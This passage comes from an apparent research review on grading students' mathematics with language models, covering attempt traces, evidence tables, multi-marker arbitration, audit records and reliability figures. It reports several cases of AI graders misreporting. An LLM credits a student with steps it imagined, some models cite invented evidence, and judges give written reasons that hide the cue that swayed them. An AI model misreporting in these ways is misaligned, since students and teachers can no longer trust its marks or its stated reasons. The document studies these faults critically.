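Rachatasumrit and Koedinger think that students' habits explain the difference. Some students open hints as soon as they can, some never do, and some "game the system" by clicking through hints to reach the answer. A count of hints and errors therefore measures habits as well as knowledge. Over many students, the count may still help a platform judge how hard a question is, but it is a weak basis for one student's mark.

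### Productive persistence and wheel-spinning

A long trace of attempts can come from a student who is slowly learning or from one who is stuck. Researchers call the second case wheel-spinning, which means spending too much time on a skill without mastering it. Under an early definition, students were wheel-spinning if they did ten or more problems without getting three in a row right.

Kai, Heffernan and colleagues, in *Decision tree modeling of wheel-spinning and productive persistence in Skill Builders*, thought this definition included many students who went on to learn the skill. They looked at ASSISTments students who had worked on at least ten problems in a set and added a one-question delayed test. They counted persistence as productive if the student got three in a row right on or after the tenth problem and then passed the delayed test, and as wheel-spinning otherwise. Of 8,948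 cases, 2,093 were productive and 6,855 (77%) were wheel-spinning.

The researchers then tried to tell the two apart from students' behaviour in the first ten problems. Their best model, which combined 15 features, had an AUC of 0.684. The clearest warning sign was using no hints on at least one problem but opening the answer-giving hint on more than one problem out of eight. The student was wheel-spinning in 89% of the 2,856 cases with this pattern. The researchers also highlight a pattern of fewer answer-giving hints and regular short gaps between problems, but its wheel-spinning rate was 78%, hardly more than the 77% for all persistent students.

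A teacher could use these patterns to decide whom to help, but a mark needs stronger evidence. A single delayed question is also unreliable, since a student can guess the answer or make a careless mistake. If a school wants to reward persistence, it would be safer to award the points after a later test than to base them on the number of attempts.

### Claim, evidence and task

Evidence-centred design helps assessment designers avoid over-interpreting a trace. The designer starts with a claim about the student, decides what observable behaviour would support or weaken it, and builds a task in which that behaviour can occur.

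Kai and colleagues describe how researchers used this process for Physics Playground, a computer game about physics:

- **Claim:** the player persists when a problem is difficult.
- **Evidence:** the time the player spends on levels that they do not solve.
- **Task:** a choice of levels, some of them hard enough for players to fail.

Among 154 students, the measure correlated with how long they kept trying at a separate set of word puzzles, especially for those who struggled in the game. It also predicted how much the students learned, while their own ratings of their persistence did not.

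Part C of the invented task reads "finds and corrects own errors". The best evidence for this would be a wrong answer that the student corrects before being told it is wrong. The task rarely allows this, because the platform marks each wrong answer as soon as the student enters it. The student then has to locate the error but doesn't have to notice that there is one.

Before marking an entry, the platform could ask the student to check it and submit either the same answer or a new one. A student who puts −3 back into the equation will see that it fails. If the student then changes the entry to 3, the trace contains direct evidence for the claim.

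### How StatusKT extracts evidence from written working

StatusKT uses LLMs to find evidence in a student's working without a rubric that a teacher has written in advance. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes*, built it to predict whether a student will answer the next problem correctly. For each problem in a student's history, it works in four steps:

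1. An LLM reads the problem and its topic and writes a list of indicators, which are things a good solution should involve.
2. A second LLM request takes the role of the student and responds to each indicator from the student's written working.
3. A third request judges whether each response satisfies its indicator and returns 1 or 0.
4. Code calculates the share of indicators met in each of four strands of mathematical proficiency.

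For a strand d with a set of indicators I_d, the share is

MP_d = (1 / |I_d|) · Σ E_k

where E_k is 1 if the student met indicator k and 0 if not. The researchers left out a fifth strand, a student's attitude to mathematics, because written working reveals too little about it.

Their instructions to the LLM include an example problem that asks how many points on the curve y = (2x − 3)/(2x + 5) have integer coordinates. The student rewrote the equation as y = 1 − 8/(2x + 5), so 2x + 5 must divide 8. Because 2x + 5 is always odd, it can only be 1 or −1, which gives two points. The student listed all the divisors of 8, including the even ones, solved two cases and chose the correct answer.

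| Strand | What it covers | Indicators met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | the ideas behind the problem | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Strategic competence | choosing a method | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Procedural fluency | carrying out the steps | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Adaptive reasoning | justifying the result | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |

The student's answer was right, but the shares show that the working contained no justification. They also show two weaknesses in the method. The only unmet indicator in strategic competence was an optional second way to check the answer, and without it the share would have been 1. The LLM also counted the calculation of the two y-values as met, although the student had left them blank. In the second request it wrote that they were "likely" −7 and 9, and in the third it credited the student with them.

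This follows from the instructions, which let the LLM imagine steps that a student seems to have skipped and have the third request treat those guesses as the student's own answers. Using the guesses may be reasonable for a prediction, since a student who got this far could probably have done the arithmetic, but a mark based on them gives credit for work that is not on the page.

### How much did StatusKT help?

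Park and colleagues tested StatusKT on 22,289 sessions from 1,343 students on a Korean tablet platform. Each session was one student's handwritten work on one problem. They added the four shares to ten existing models that predict students' answers. As a comparison, they gave the same models the text of the working without any indicators.

The text alone did not reliably help, as AUC fell in six of the ten models and rose in four. With the four shares, AUC rose in all ten, by an average of about 0.009. The strongest model improved from 0.6735 to 0.6773. The gain was statistically significant in eight models, so it is probably real, but it is too small to show that the shares measure understanding well.

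The researchers also had people check 590 indicators from 50 solutions. These reviewers judged 56% appropriate and consistent with the student's solution and answer, 36% valid ideas that did not match the student's final answer, and 8% unnecessary. The share judged fully appropriate was 68% for solutions with a correct answer and 45% for those with a wrong one. The indicators were therefore less reliable for students with wrong answers, whose partial understanding a teacher most needs to identify.

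Some errors began with the transcription of the handwriting, and 15 of 100 sampled transcriptions had major mistakes. The LLM was also instructed to rearrange the student's lines into a logical order, which could hide that a student wrote the answer before the reasons. A later request corrected the transcription with the model solution available. This risks the problem Kawakatsu and Ishiyama observed, in which a model replaces a student's false equation with a true one. A system that grades process should keep the lines in their original order, with the time of each pen stroke if the tablet records it.

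### Collecting evidence across several questions

A rubric can also treat different questions as evidence for one claim. The rubric in *Human-in-the-Loop Benchmarking of Heterogeneous LLMs for Automated Competency Assessment*, for Grade 10 mathematics in Nepal, does this by linking each level of a competency to particular questions. For matrices, it links them as follows:

| Competency | Level | Question that provides the evidence |
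|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Awareness | find the determinant and adjoint of a 2 × 2 matrix |
| Knowledge | Application | find the value of k that makes a matrix singular |
| Knowledge | Mastery | solve simultaneous equations with matrices |
| Behaviour and correlation | Influence | explain why two systems with zero determinants have different solutions |

A teacher can trace a student's level back to an answer in the script. For example, a student who finds the determinant and k but cannot solve the simultaneous equations has reached the Application level.

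Two of the four competencies, comprehension and operational fluency, do not depend on particular questions. The marker has to look through the whole script for signs of them, such as a student relating earlier ideas to the current problem, so assigning their levels takes much more judgement.

The researchers had four LLMs assign levels to 33 students and compared these with the levels two teachers assigned. The teachers agreed closely with each other (quadratic weighted kappa 0.865). The best LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.385 with one teacher and 0.346 with the other, and Llama 3.3 70B was slightly worse than chance. The teachers had helped design the rubric and the questions, which probably raised their agreement. The LLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The sample of 33 students from one school is also too small for a firm conclusion about any of the LLMs tested.

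When preparing the scripts, the researchers also left out pages with crossed-out answers and scribbles, which removed some evidence of process. On paper, a crossed-out line is often the only sign that a student noticed a mistake, and applying a criterion like Part C would require it.

### Collecting evidence across several attempts

Wandel, Stotko and colleagues (2025) tested *PyEvalAI* in a university course on numerical methods, where students could submit each exercise up to three times and got a score each time. The submissions were mathematical derivations or Python code. Tests written by the teaching staff checked the code, and an LLM running on the university's own computer compared each submission with a sample solution. Feedback took about a minute and a half on average, while tutors had typically needed a week.

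Twenty volunteers handed in 277 submissions. Tutors checked all of them and kept the LLM's score in 65.7% of cases. Because the tutors could see the LLM's scores, they may have agreed with them more often than if they had marked independently.

Scores usually rose from one attempt to the next. On exercises that students submitted three times, the average score went from 58% to 63% to 87%. Part of this improvement arises because students have no reason to try again after getting full marks, so the last attempt tends to be the best one even if some of the gain is luck.

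Luck affects scores because the LLM's marking is inconsistent. Wandel and colleagues made it deterministic, so the same text always gets the same score, but small edits could still lower a score. Of the 95 resubmissions, 66 scored higher than the previous attempt, 16 scored the same and 13 scored lower. If the school keeps the best score, students with more attempts have more chances of a lucky one. If it keeps the last, a student who tidies up a good solution may lose points.

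PyEvalAI also marks each submission separately. A student who understood the feedback and one who copied a phrase from it could get the same score on their second attempt. To tell them apart, the LLM would need both versions and the feedback the student read in between, and the rubric would need a criterion for how the answer changed.

### Grading a conversation

A chat record contains more of a student's reasoning than a list of entries does. In LLteacher, which Furfaro and Mosciatti built for statistics courses, students do their homework by talking to an LLM that has the teacher's solution and instructions never to reveal it. The teacher then grades the homework by reading the whole conversation. The published examples are simulated, and the paper has no data on how consistently teachers grade these conversations or how long grading takes.

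Reading every conversation could take longer than marking the homework, so Mike Kentz, a teacher interviewed by EdSurge, limits conversations to around ten messages. He develops the criteria with his students by comparing a strong chat with a poor one. In one task, students explain an idea such as tangent lines to an AI that plays a confused classmate. Kentz compares the present situation to the early days of composition studies, when teachers had not yet agreed how to judge an essay.

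Deciding whose ideas are in the record can be difficult. In an LLteacher example, the LLM rephrases the student's answer and adds details. If the student then repeats the improved version, a grader who looks only at the student's messages will credit the student for the LLM's words.

Challen and Zilles wrote this problem into their rubric. Their system interviews students by text chat, and each criterion has three levels that depend on how much help the student needed. For a question about how the Turing test works, the levels are roughly these:

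- **Met:** the student describes the setup unprompted, or after a general question such as "can you say more?"
- **Partially met:** the student gives only part of it, or gives it only after a specific question such as "who takes part?"
- **Not started:** the student adds nothing beyond what the interviewer has already said.

The interview took place in a course on AI, but the same levels would work for mathematics. They require the grader to read both sides of the conversation.

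### An evidence table for Part C

For Part C, the LLM should return a table in which every judgement cites at least one event. *ClickSight* (Radmehr, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence for students' click records in science simulations. Its LLM first selects the relevant events, then explains what each one indicates, and finally assigns a level. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a system in which three LLMs each score a whole oral examination and must quote the student's words for every score. As with the quoted lines in Part B, a rule can check that each cited event exists.

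For the invented student, the table might look like this:

| Judgement | Events cited | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The student realised that a root was missing | E1, E2 | fairly strong: the platform said only "incorrect", and the student added a second root without a hint |
| The student found the sign error | E2, E3, E4 | unclear: the hint came before the correction |
| The student corrected the sign error | E4 | strong: the rule accepted "2 and 3" |
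| The student understands why the roots are 2 and 3 | E5 | some: the factorisation is correct, but the student wrote it after the correct answer |

The second row is ambiguous because several explanations fit the events. The hint may have been a reminder to put each root back into the equation, in which case the student found the error by checking. Or the hint may have been that the second root has the wrong sign, in which case the student only had to follow an instruction. The student may also have ignored the hint and guessed. After "2 and −3" failed, changing the sign of the 3 was an obvious next try, and it happened to be right.

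A log that records only "hint opened" does not show how much the hint helped, so the platform should store the hint's text as well. Using the levels from Challen and Zilles, a correction after a general reminder to check would meet the criterion, and one after a hint about the sign would meet it only partly. The student could still have guessed in either case, so a short follow-up question, such as "How can you tell that −3 is not a root?", would give the LLM an explanation to judge.

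The criterion also needs changing, because an all-or-nothing verdict would give the student either 0 or 2 points for mixed evidence. The school could split it into C1, "finds an error without being told where it is", and C2, "corrects the error", each worth 1 point. The student would earn C2. For C1, the missing root at E1 counts in the student's favour, but the sign error is unclear. The system should therefore leave that point for the teacher to decide and attach the events.

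### Do LLMs judge whole traces as teachers do?

There is very little evidence on this question. It is hard to find published studies that compare how an LLM and teachers judge the same complete trace of a student's mathematics attempts. The closest studies cover other subjects or measure something slightly different.

Challen and Zilles come nearest, although their subject was AI literacy and their class had 11 students. During each interview, an LLM updated its grade after every message. After the course, the researchers had LLMs regrade each finished transcript as a whole. The original system gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while a different model gave it to only 2 when regrading. The two sets of grades matched exactly in 35% of cases.

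The researchers traced most of the gap to the method of grading, because the original model also gave lower grades when it read the transcripts whole. Grading message by message had given students too much credit for ideas that the interviewer had drawn out of them. To confirm this, they simulated a student who knew everything but offered only one fact per question. The live system marked every criterion as met and gave this student the top grade, while a later reading of the whole transcript gave the second-lowest of the four grades. This is a reason for a mathematics platform to judge Part C once the trace is complete and not after each attempt.

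The two researchers also graded ten of the transcripts without seeing the LLMs' grades. They agreed with each other on six, and the two LLMs that had read the whole transcripts agreed with each other on seven. The original system's grades were at the lenient end of the range. Ten transcripts are too few to establish how accurate the LLMs are, especially since the researchers chose them partly because the graders disagreed about them. But the results suggest that people also disagree about how much credit to give for a prompted answer.

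ClickSight is a larger test, with 365 students in two simulations, but it checked the models against rules from earlier research instead of teachers' judgements. GPT-5 assigned the right level in about 96% of cases in a pharmacy simulation and 82% in a chemistry one. Some of its wrong judgements in the chemistry simulation cited real events that seemed to support them. A smaller open model assigned the right level in 81% of cases but gave adequate evidence in only 51%. A rule that checks whether the cited events happened would therefore catch invented evidence but not a mistaken reading of real events.

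Radmehr and colleagues also found that the LLM did better on the harder strategies when code had already counted the relevant actions. This supports having code count the attempts and hints in a mathematics trace before the LLM judges it.

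## Who should work out the final mark, and can it be explained?

The invented student has 4 points for Part A from the rule, 3 for Part B from the LLM's verdicts, and 1 for correcting the error in Part C. The teacher still has to decide the last point in Part C. To produce the final mark, ordinary code can add up the points, an LLM can choose a mark from all the evidence, or two LLMs can mark separately and a third can settle their disagreements.

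### Adding up separate verdicts

With a fixed sum, the student gets 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 out of 10, or 9 if the teacher awards the last point. The UCLouvain pipeline adds up its criteria this way. Anyone who has the verdicts can repeat the sum, and a student can dispute a single line. For example, if the student persuades the teacher that the written solution gives the reason B3 requires, the mark rises by 1.

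A fixed sum also limits the damage an LLM can do, because the LLM controls at most 4 points in Part B. In Sapkota and Murshed's proposed workflow, code enforces these limits after each LLM response. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes a similar design in the Duolingo English Test, where an LLM's rating can affect only one component of the writing score. The test's developers argue that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

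A fixed sum ignores evidence its author did not foresee. Suppose the student's written solution had ended with "I first put −3, but 9 + 15 + 6 is not 0", which would be good evidence that the student can find errors. If the rules for Part C pulled out only the entries and the hint, the LLM judging Part C would not receive that sentence, and the mark would stay at 8. The system could let the LLM report such evidence in a note that carries no points. If the teacher then decided to reward it, the school could change the rubric and re-mark every student's work.

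The weights are also a judgement. Here, the school has decided that a correct entry is worth four times as much as the reason in B3. Calculating the mark as a sum makes that decision visible, but the decision can still be bad.

### One overall judgement

An LLM that reads everything could give credit for an unexpected sentence. It could also recognise that an early false claim makes the later steps of a long proof worthless, whereas a summed score might still include points for each of them.

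The tool in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* comes close to this arrangement. Researchers built it for first-year students at Imperial College London, and a version runs on the university's homework platform, Lambda Feedback. The workflow that did best in their tests has three steps:

1. An LLM turns a general mark scheme into one for the particular question.
2. An LLM compares the student's solution with that scheme and writes feedback without a grade.
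3. Another LLM receives the question, the marking criteria and the feedback, and returns a grade from 0 to 5.

The researchers don't give the last LLM the student's work, because they wanted the grade to depend on the feedback. They use the grade only to test how good the feedback is, and students on Lambda Feedback get only the comments. The results therefore show how well an LLM can turn a written assessment into one mark, but not how such marks work in a real course.

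The test used 65 solutions written by three students on the research team, some with deliberate errors. Two human markers gave the same grade to 32.3% of them, and their grades had a correlation of 0.49. The researchers then reconciled the two sets of grades. They tried five models for the last step and reported the worst result for each combination of workflow and feedback model. The best combination, which used GPT-4.1 for feedback, still reached a correlation of 0.57 with the reconciled grades.

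This does not show that the tool marks better than a person. The human figure compares two sets of uncorrected grades, while the tool's figure uses a reference from which the researchers had already removed some errors. They also used 32 of the questions to develop the instructions.

The last step, turning feedback into a grade, was sensitive to things that should not affect a mark. GPT-4o gave lower grades when the feedback used "correctly identifies" rather than "proves", and in one case such a change moved the grade from 0 to 5. The choice of model also mattered in another workflow, where GPT-5 wrote the feedback. The correlation with human grades was 0.55 when GPT-5 mini turned that feedback into grades, but 0.04 when the smaller GPT-4.1 nano did. Both models used the same feedback, which did not specify how much each remark should count.

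An error in the first step can also carry through to the end. In a deliberately hard test, the researchers asked how much of a secret key an attacker could learn from a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the key's first 1,000 binary digits. There were only about 65,000 candidates, so in a largely correct solution the attacker checked each one against the fingerprint. Three versions of the tool, running on GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5, rejected this solution on the grounds that the attacker would learn nothing. The researchers traced this largely to the mark scheme the tool had written for itself, which they could do only because the tool had saved it. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well solve the problem.

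### The invented student under an overall judgement

On Imperial's scale, 4 means a correct solution with minor mistakes, such as small omitted steps. A 3 means a correct approach with significant gaps, such as insufficient justification. The missing reason in Part B could fit either description. If the school applied the scale to the whole task and doubled the result, two plausible judgements would be:

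| Reasoning | Grade out of 5 | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both roots and the factorisation are right, and the missing reason is a small omitted step | 4 | 8 |
| The right answer came after two wrong entries and a hint, and the solution does not justify its main step | 3 | 6 |

Both judgements describe the work accurately. The first gives the same mark as the fixed sum, but only by coincidence, because neither judgement assigns points to anything. A student who got 6 could not tell whether they had lost one point, two or none for the hint. The only way to dispute the mark would be to ask for another overall judgement.

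### Two markers and an arbitrator

*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) describes TC-MAG, a system for marking primary pupils' short mathematics answers in Singapore. Geniebook, an education technology company, funded the research and employs two of the three researchers.

Before building the system, the researchers watched five teachers mark and saw that two teachers sometimes gave the same mark for different reasons. One deducted a mark for a missing unit, while another deducted a single mark for both the missing unit and the wrong form of answer. When another pupil included the unit but left the answer in the wrong form, the first teacher gave full marks, and a senior teacher overruled this. Comparing only the totals can therefore miss a disagreement that affects the next pupil's mark.

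TC-MAG works in five steps:

1. An LLM picks out the relevant rules from the company's marking guidelines.
2. An LLM writes a rubric based on the model solution.
3. Two LLM markers separately judge the value, the unit and the format at each step of the rubric.
4. If they differ on any criterion, even with equal totals, an arbitrator chooses one marker's result and cites the rubric step or guideline that the other got wrong.
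5. An LLM labels the mark as high or low confidence.

The researchers tested the system with OpenAI's o3 model on 2,000 typed answers, 500 for each size of question. They compared both the system's marks and the marks teachers had given in their normal work with reference marks that a senior teacher had checked. The table uses ordinary kappa for one-mark questions and quadratic weighted kappa for the others.

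| Marks available | TC-MAG kappa | Teachers' kappa | TC-MAG exact agreement | Teachers' exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.968 | 0.948 | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.882 | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 0.787 | 84.0% | 72.2% |

The differences were statistically significant only for questions worth three or four marks. The teachers worked under ordinary time pressure and did not know that the researchers would study their accuracy. However, according to the paper, both sets of human marks came from two teachers and a senior colleague, so it is unclear why the routine marks were so much worse than the reference marks.

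The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement. On questions worth two to four marks, TC-MAG matched the reference mark 87.8% of the time with o3, but only 68.5% with the older GPT-4o. With a single prompt to reason step by step, o3 matched it 81.3% of the time. On one-mark questions, that single prompt was exactly as accurate as TC-MAG.

The arbitrator helped most where pupils could earn partial credit. Replacing it with a random choice between the two markers reduced exact agreement from 84.0% to 78.0% on four-mark questions but made no difference on one-mark questions. In a pilot, adding a second marker raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and adding a third raised it by another 1.2, but accuracy fell with more than three markers.

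When both markers make the same mistake, they agree, so the arbitrator is never called and cannot correct it. TC-MAG's markers are the same model with the same instructions and differ only through randomness in the output. They also share a rubric, and 37% of the system's errors came from rubrics that did not fit the question, such as one with more steps than marks. Another 21% came from markers ignoring instructions, for example by giving credit for unlabelled intermediate results.

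Using two different LLMs might avoid some shared mistakes, although Gupta and Joshi found that leading models often make the same ones. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) has a judge model choose between the rubric decisions and feedback of two LLMs. The judge is instructed to solve the problem itself first. This could help it spot an error, but the judge might also prefer its own wrong answer, as GPT-4 did with the place-value question in AMMORE.

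### When the exact check and the LLM disagree

The school should decide how to handle conflicts before marking starts. A reasonable principle is that an exact check decides only the criterion it tests:

| Exact check | LLM's view of the working | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong | Sound | The student gets the method points but not the answer points, and a teacher looks for a typing slip or a misread answer |
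| Answer right | Unsound | The student gets the answer points but not the method points |
| Answer unreadable | Either | The rule gives no verdict, and the answer goes to the LLM or a teacher |
| A step fails the check | The same step is correct | The check decides if the working is typed, and a teacher decides if software read it from handwriting |

If the invented student had stopped after entering "2 and −3" but had submitted the same written solution, Part A would be worth 0, Part B would still be worth 3, and Part C would be worth 0 because the student never corrected the entry. The LLM's praise for the factorisation would not add points to Part A, and the wrong entry would not take any away from Part B. However, the written solution gives the roots as 2 and 3, so a teacher should check whether the student mistyped the answer.

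Some teachers might want the exact check to cap the total, for example at half marks when the final answer is wrong. The student in UCLouvain's trigonometry question got 6 out of 8 because the rubric took off 2 points for a missing negative root. A half-marks cap would reduce the score to 4, so the student would lose another 2 points for the same mistake.

The argument for a cap is that an LLM can give a fluent but wrong solution too many marks. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judgements about as much as deliberate attempts to persuade, even though the image, question and answer stayed the same. In Uma and colleagues' pilot, a single LLM gave full marks to answers that listed all the factors of two numbers when the question asked for the highest common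 factor.

A cap would limit such errors, but it would also penalise students whose reasoning was good. It makes sense to send these conflicts to a teacher and reserve caps for questions where a wrong answer makes the work useless, such as a drug-dose calculation. The rubric should state the cap in advance.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A rule's log records the cause of its verdict. For example, if STACK's potential response tree rejects an answer, the log shows which test failed, and running that test again gives the same result. An LLM's written reason is text generated by the same model that produced the verdict, and it may not describe the verdict's real cause.

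One way to test this is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) argues that a faithful judge should either ignore the change or say that it affected the decision. *The Silent Judge* (2025) asked LLMs to choose between two answers, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. On one set of questions, swapping the labels shifted verdicts towards the "new" answer by 30% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the written justifications mentioned the labels. Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, calls this tendency to fit explanations to cues instead of evidence "rationalization bias".

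*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to rubric marking. Nine open LLMs scored transcripts of primary mathematics lessons from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Each LLM also listed the ten sentences that had most influenced its score. The researchers removed those sentences one at a time and had the LLM rescore the transcript. With all ten removed, the average score had changed by about 0.39 points for the most affected model and 0.03 for the least affected.

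Removing random sentences from transcripts had almost no effect, so the sentences the LLMs named did matter a little. The researchers also applied SHAP, which estimates how much each sentence contributes to a score, to smaller models trained for the task. On average, only one or two of the ten sentences SHAP identified were also on an LLM's list.

This is weak evidence about marking students' work. Giving every transcript the median score would have been more accurate than any of the LLMs, and ten sentences are a small part of a transcript covering 15 minutes of a lesson.

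Separate scores for each criterion may not come from separate judgements either. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang and colleagues examined 25 small open models as they scored English writing. In longer tasks, they found partly separate internal patterns for criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. But when they adjusted the grammar pattern for answers with deliberately damaged grammar, the score changed hardly more than when they adjusted the pattern for a different criterion. The models had not been trained to follow instructions and were much smaller than those in the marking systems above, so the result may not carry over.

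A school can run its own test on mathematics work. For the invented student, it could add the line "a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero" to the written solution and have the LLM mark it again. The verdict on B3 should change to "met", and those on B1 and B2 should stay the same. If the verdict on B3 does not change, the LLM probably did not base it on the missing reason.

An LLM's explanation can be useful even when it does not describe what actually caused the mark. For example, a student or teacher can check the claim "The solution does not say why the roots follow from the factorisation" against the page. Human examiners may not know exactly why they chose a mark either, and the question in an appeal is normally whether the rubric supports the mark. The explanation should therefore point to a particular line and criterion.

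A detailed explanation can also make a wrong mark more convincing. Uma and colleagues had 14 teachers review TC-MAG's marks with either a full step-by-step explanation or a short summary. Among the high-confidence marks they looked at, teachers corrected 57% of the wrong ones with the full explanation and 64% with the summary. They also overturned a smaller share of correct marks with the full explanation (5% against 13%). One teacher reasoned that the AI was using the correct rubric, so its mark was probably correct too.

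### How students receive AI marks

Students can like AI marking and still prefer feedback from a person. *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026) surveyed students whose class projects had been marked by AI. They rated the grading 4.2 for fairness and 4.12 for clarity (higher is better). However, 60% thought the teaching assistants' feedback was fairer, even though the AI had given higher grades, and 55% trusted the assistants' feedback more.

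Telling students how a grader works may raise their opinion of its accuracy without making them more willing to use it. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* describes a randomised trial with 155 students on an introductory computing course, who wrote explanations of short programs. One group read that the grader judged overall meaning instead of keywords, and saw how accurate it had been on earlier students' answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, this group rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90, and the other students rated it at 0.59. The two groups were about equally willing to have it grade examinations, at 0.78 for the informed group and 0.84 for the others.

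Both groups were fairly positive, perhaps because the course already used automatic grading and let students appeal to staff. Some students still wanted a person to check marks that counted. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* also cites an earlier study of proofs by induction, in which only about half the students were satisfied with the automatic grader. Students may be less willing to trust automatic graders with complex mathematics.

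Focus groups in the *OpRaise Report*, on AI in university assessment, saw assessment as part of a "social contract" between students and staff. A more accurate system would not settle concerns about that contract. One compromise is to show students the AI's mark for reference only. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a calculus course with over 500 students did this and kept the teaching assistants' scores as the official ones.

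### What a record must hold

Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's examinations regulator Ofqual, has said that students taking important examinations should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), he also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI were the main marker. Appeals will be easier if the system saves everything that went into the mark when it gives it. For the invented student, the record should include:

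| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| The original work and any transcription | The typed entries, the written solution and the attempt trace, with the text of the hint |
| The question, answer key and rubric, with version numbers | The version of the rubric that split Part C into two criteria |
| Each rule, its settings and its result | "2 and −3" failed because −3 gives 30 |
| Each LLM's exact version, settings and instructions, with the date | The model that judged Part B, not just its brand name |
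| Each LLM's full output, including any that the system rejected | Both markers' verdicts and the arbitrator's choice |
| The points and evidence for each criterion | B3: 0 points, no reason after the factorisation |
| The calculation, with any cap or conflict rule | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, no cap |
| Any change by a person, with the reason | The teacher's decision on the last point in Part C |

Students do not need to see all of this. A points breakdown with the evidence would be enough for most, and staff could open the rest if a student appealed. One teacher in Uma and colleagues' study valued the detailed explanations because they would show a parent who appealed where a mark came from.

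The model version matters because companies can change a model without changing its name, as Uma and colleagues acknowledge. A school that recorded only "GPT" or "Gemini" could not tell whether the same version had marked two students. A school also needs access to the instructions. TC-MAG's instructions belong to the company, and the published excerpts are typically about a tenth of the full length, so a school using such a system would need a contract that lets it inspect the full instructions during an appeal.

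Even if the record is complete, the same model may give a different mark next time. The Imperial researchers found that OpenAI's models did not seem to be deterministic even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If a student appeals, a person should check the disputed criterion against the student's work, because running the LLM again might change the mark without showing which one was right.

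## How reliable are the language model's marks?

A language model's marks can be unreliable in four ways. They may differ from a teacher's, change when the model marks the same work again, be too harsh or too generous on average, or be less accurate for some students than for others. A system can have one of these faults without the others.

### How much do teachers differ?

Teachers disagree with each other, so an LLM cannot match all of them. In the ASSISTments data, a teacher's past grades predicted a new score better than the student's answer did. This is probably not only because some teachers are more lenient, since a teacher's average grade also reflects how able the class is. But Borchers and colleagues also found that some teachers gave credit for weak explanations. One student, asked about the rules for exponents, wrote that 6² × 6⁰ would be 3600 (it is 36) and got partial credit.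 The answer "I don't know I just kinda did it" also sometimes earned credit.

In *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, Zhang, Heffernan and Lan report a kappa of 0.083 between scorers of open-ended mathematics answers, barely above chance. The weighted kappa for a national reading test in the United States was 0.88. Kappa and weighted kappa are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in measures.

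Individual teachers also mark inconsistently. Gurung, Botelho and colleagues (2022) found in *Considerate, Unfair, or Just Fatigued?* that context and fatigue correlate with the marks teachers give. According to Borchers and colleagues, teachers in that research often changed their marks when they regraded the same answers, and they marked anonymous work slightly more harshly.

How closely two people's marks agree depends heavily on the task. *Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared people's marks on handwritten arithmetic from Ghanaian middle schools and on drawings by American elementary pupils, such as number lines. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, a study of calculus courses at the University of California, Irvine, two reviewers marked the same solutions with the same detailed rubric.

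| Work | Type of mark | How often two people agreed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 288 arithmetic answers | right or wrong | almost always |
| 150 mathematical drawings | right or wrong | about 76% (kappa 0.45) |
| 171 calculus solutions | points | about 45% |

An LLM that matched a person's marks exactly on 45% of the calculus solutions would therefore agree with that person about as well as a second person would, while one that matched on 76% of the arithmetic answers would be a poor marker.

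### Six models mark one examination

Sapkota and Murshed compared six LLM set-ups, all from 2026, on a discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions. Each set-up marked the work of about 28 students, once under the strict instruction and once under the generous one. The table shows the average distance from the human marks, in points.

| Model | Per question, strict | Per question, generous | Total, strict | Total, generous |
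|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

The generous instruction brought every model closer to the human marks, but no set-up matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of answers, averaged over the questions.

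The totals also show how the errors add up. Under the strict instruction, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was off by 2.29 points per question, or about 16.0 points over seven questions. Its error in the total was 15.96, almost the same, so a student's errors hardly ever cancelled out. The model was nearly always wrong in the same direction for a given student, presumably too harsh, since the generous instruction helped. (Claude Sonnet 4.6's strict error in the total is larger than its question errors combined, which should be impossible with complete marks. One of its marks was missing, but that seems too little to explain the gap.)

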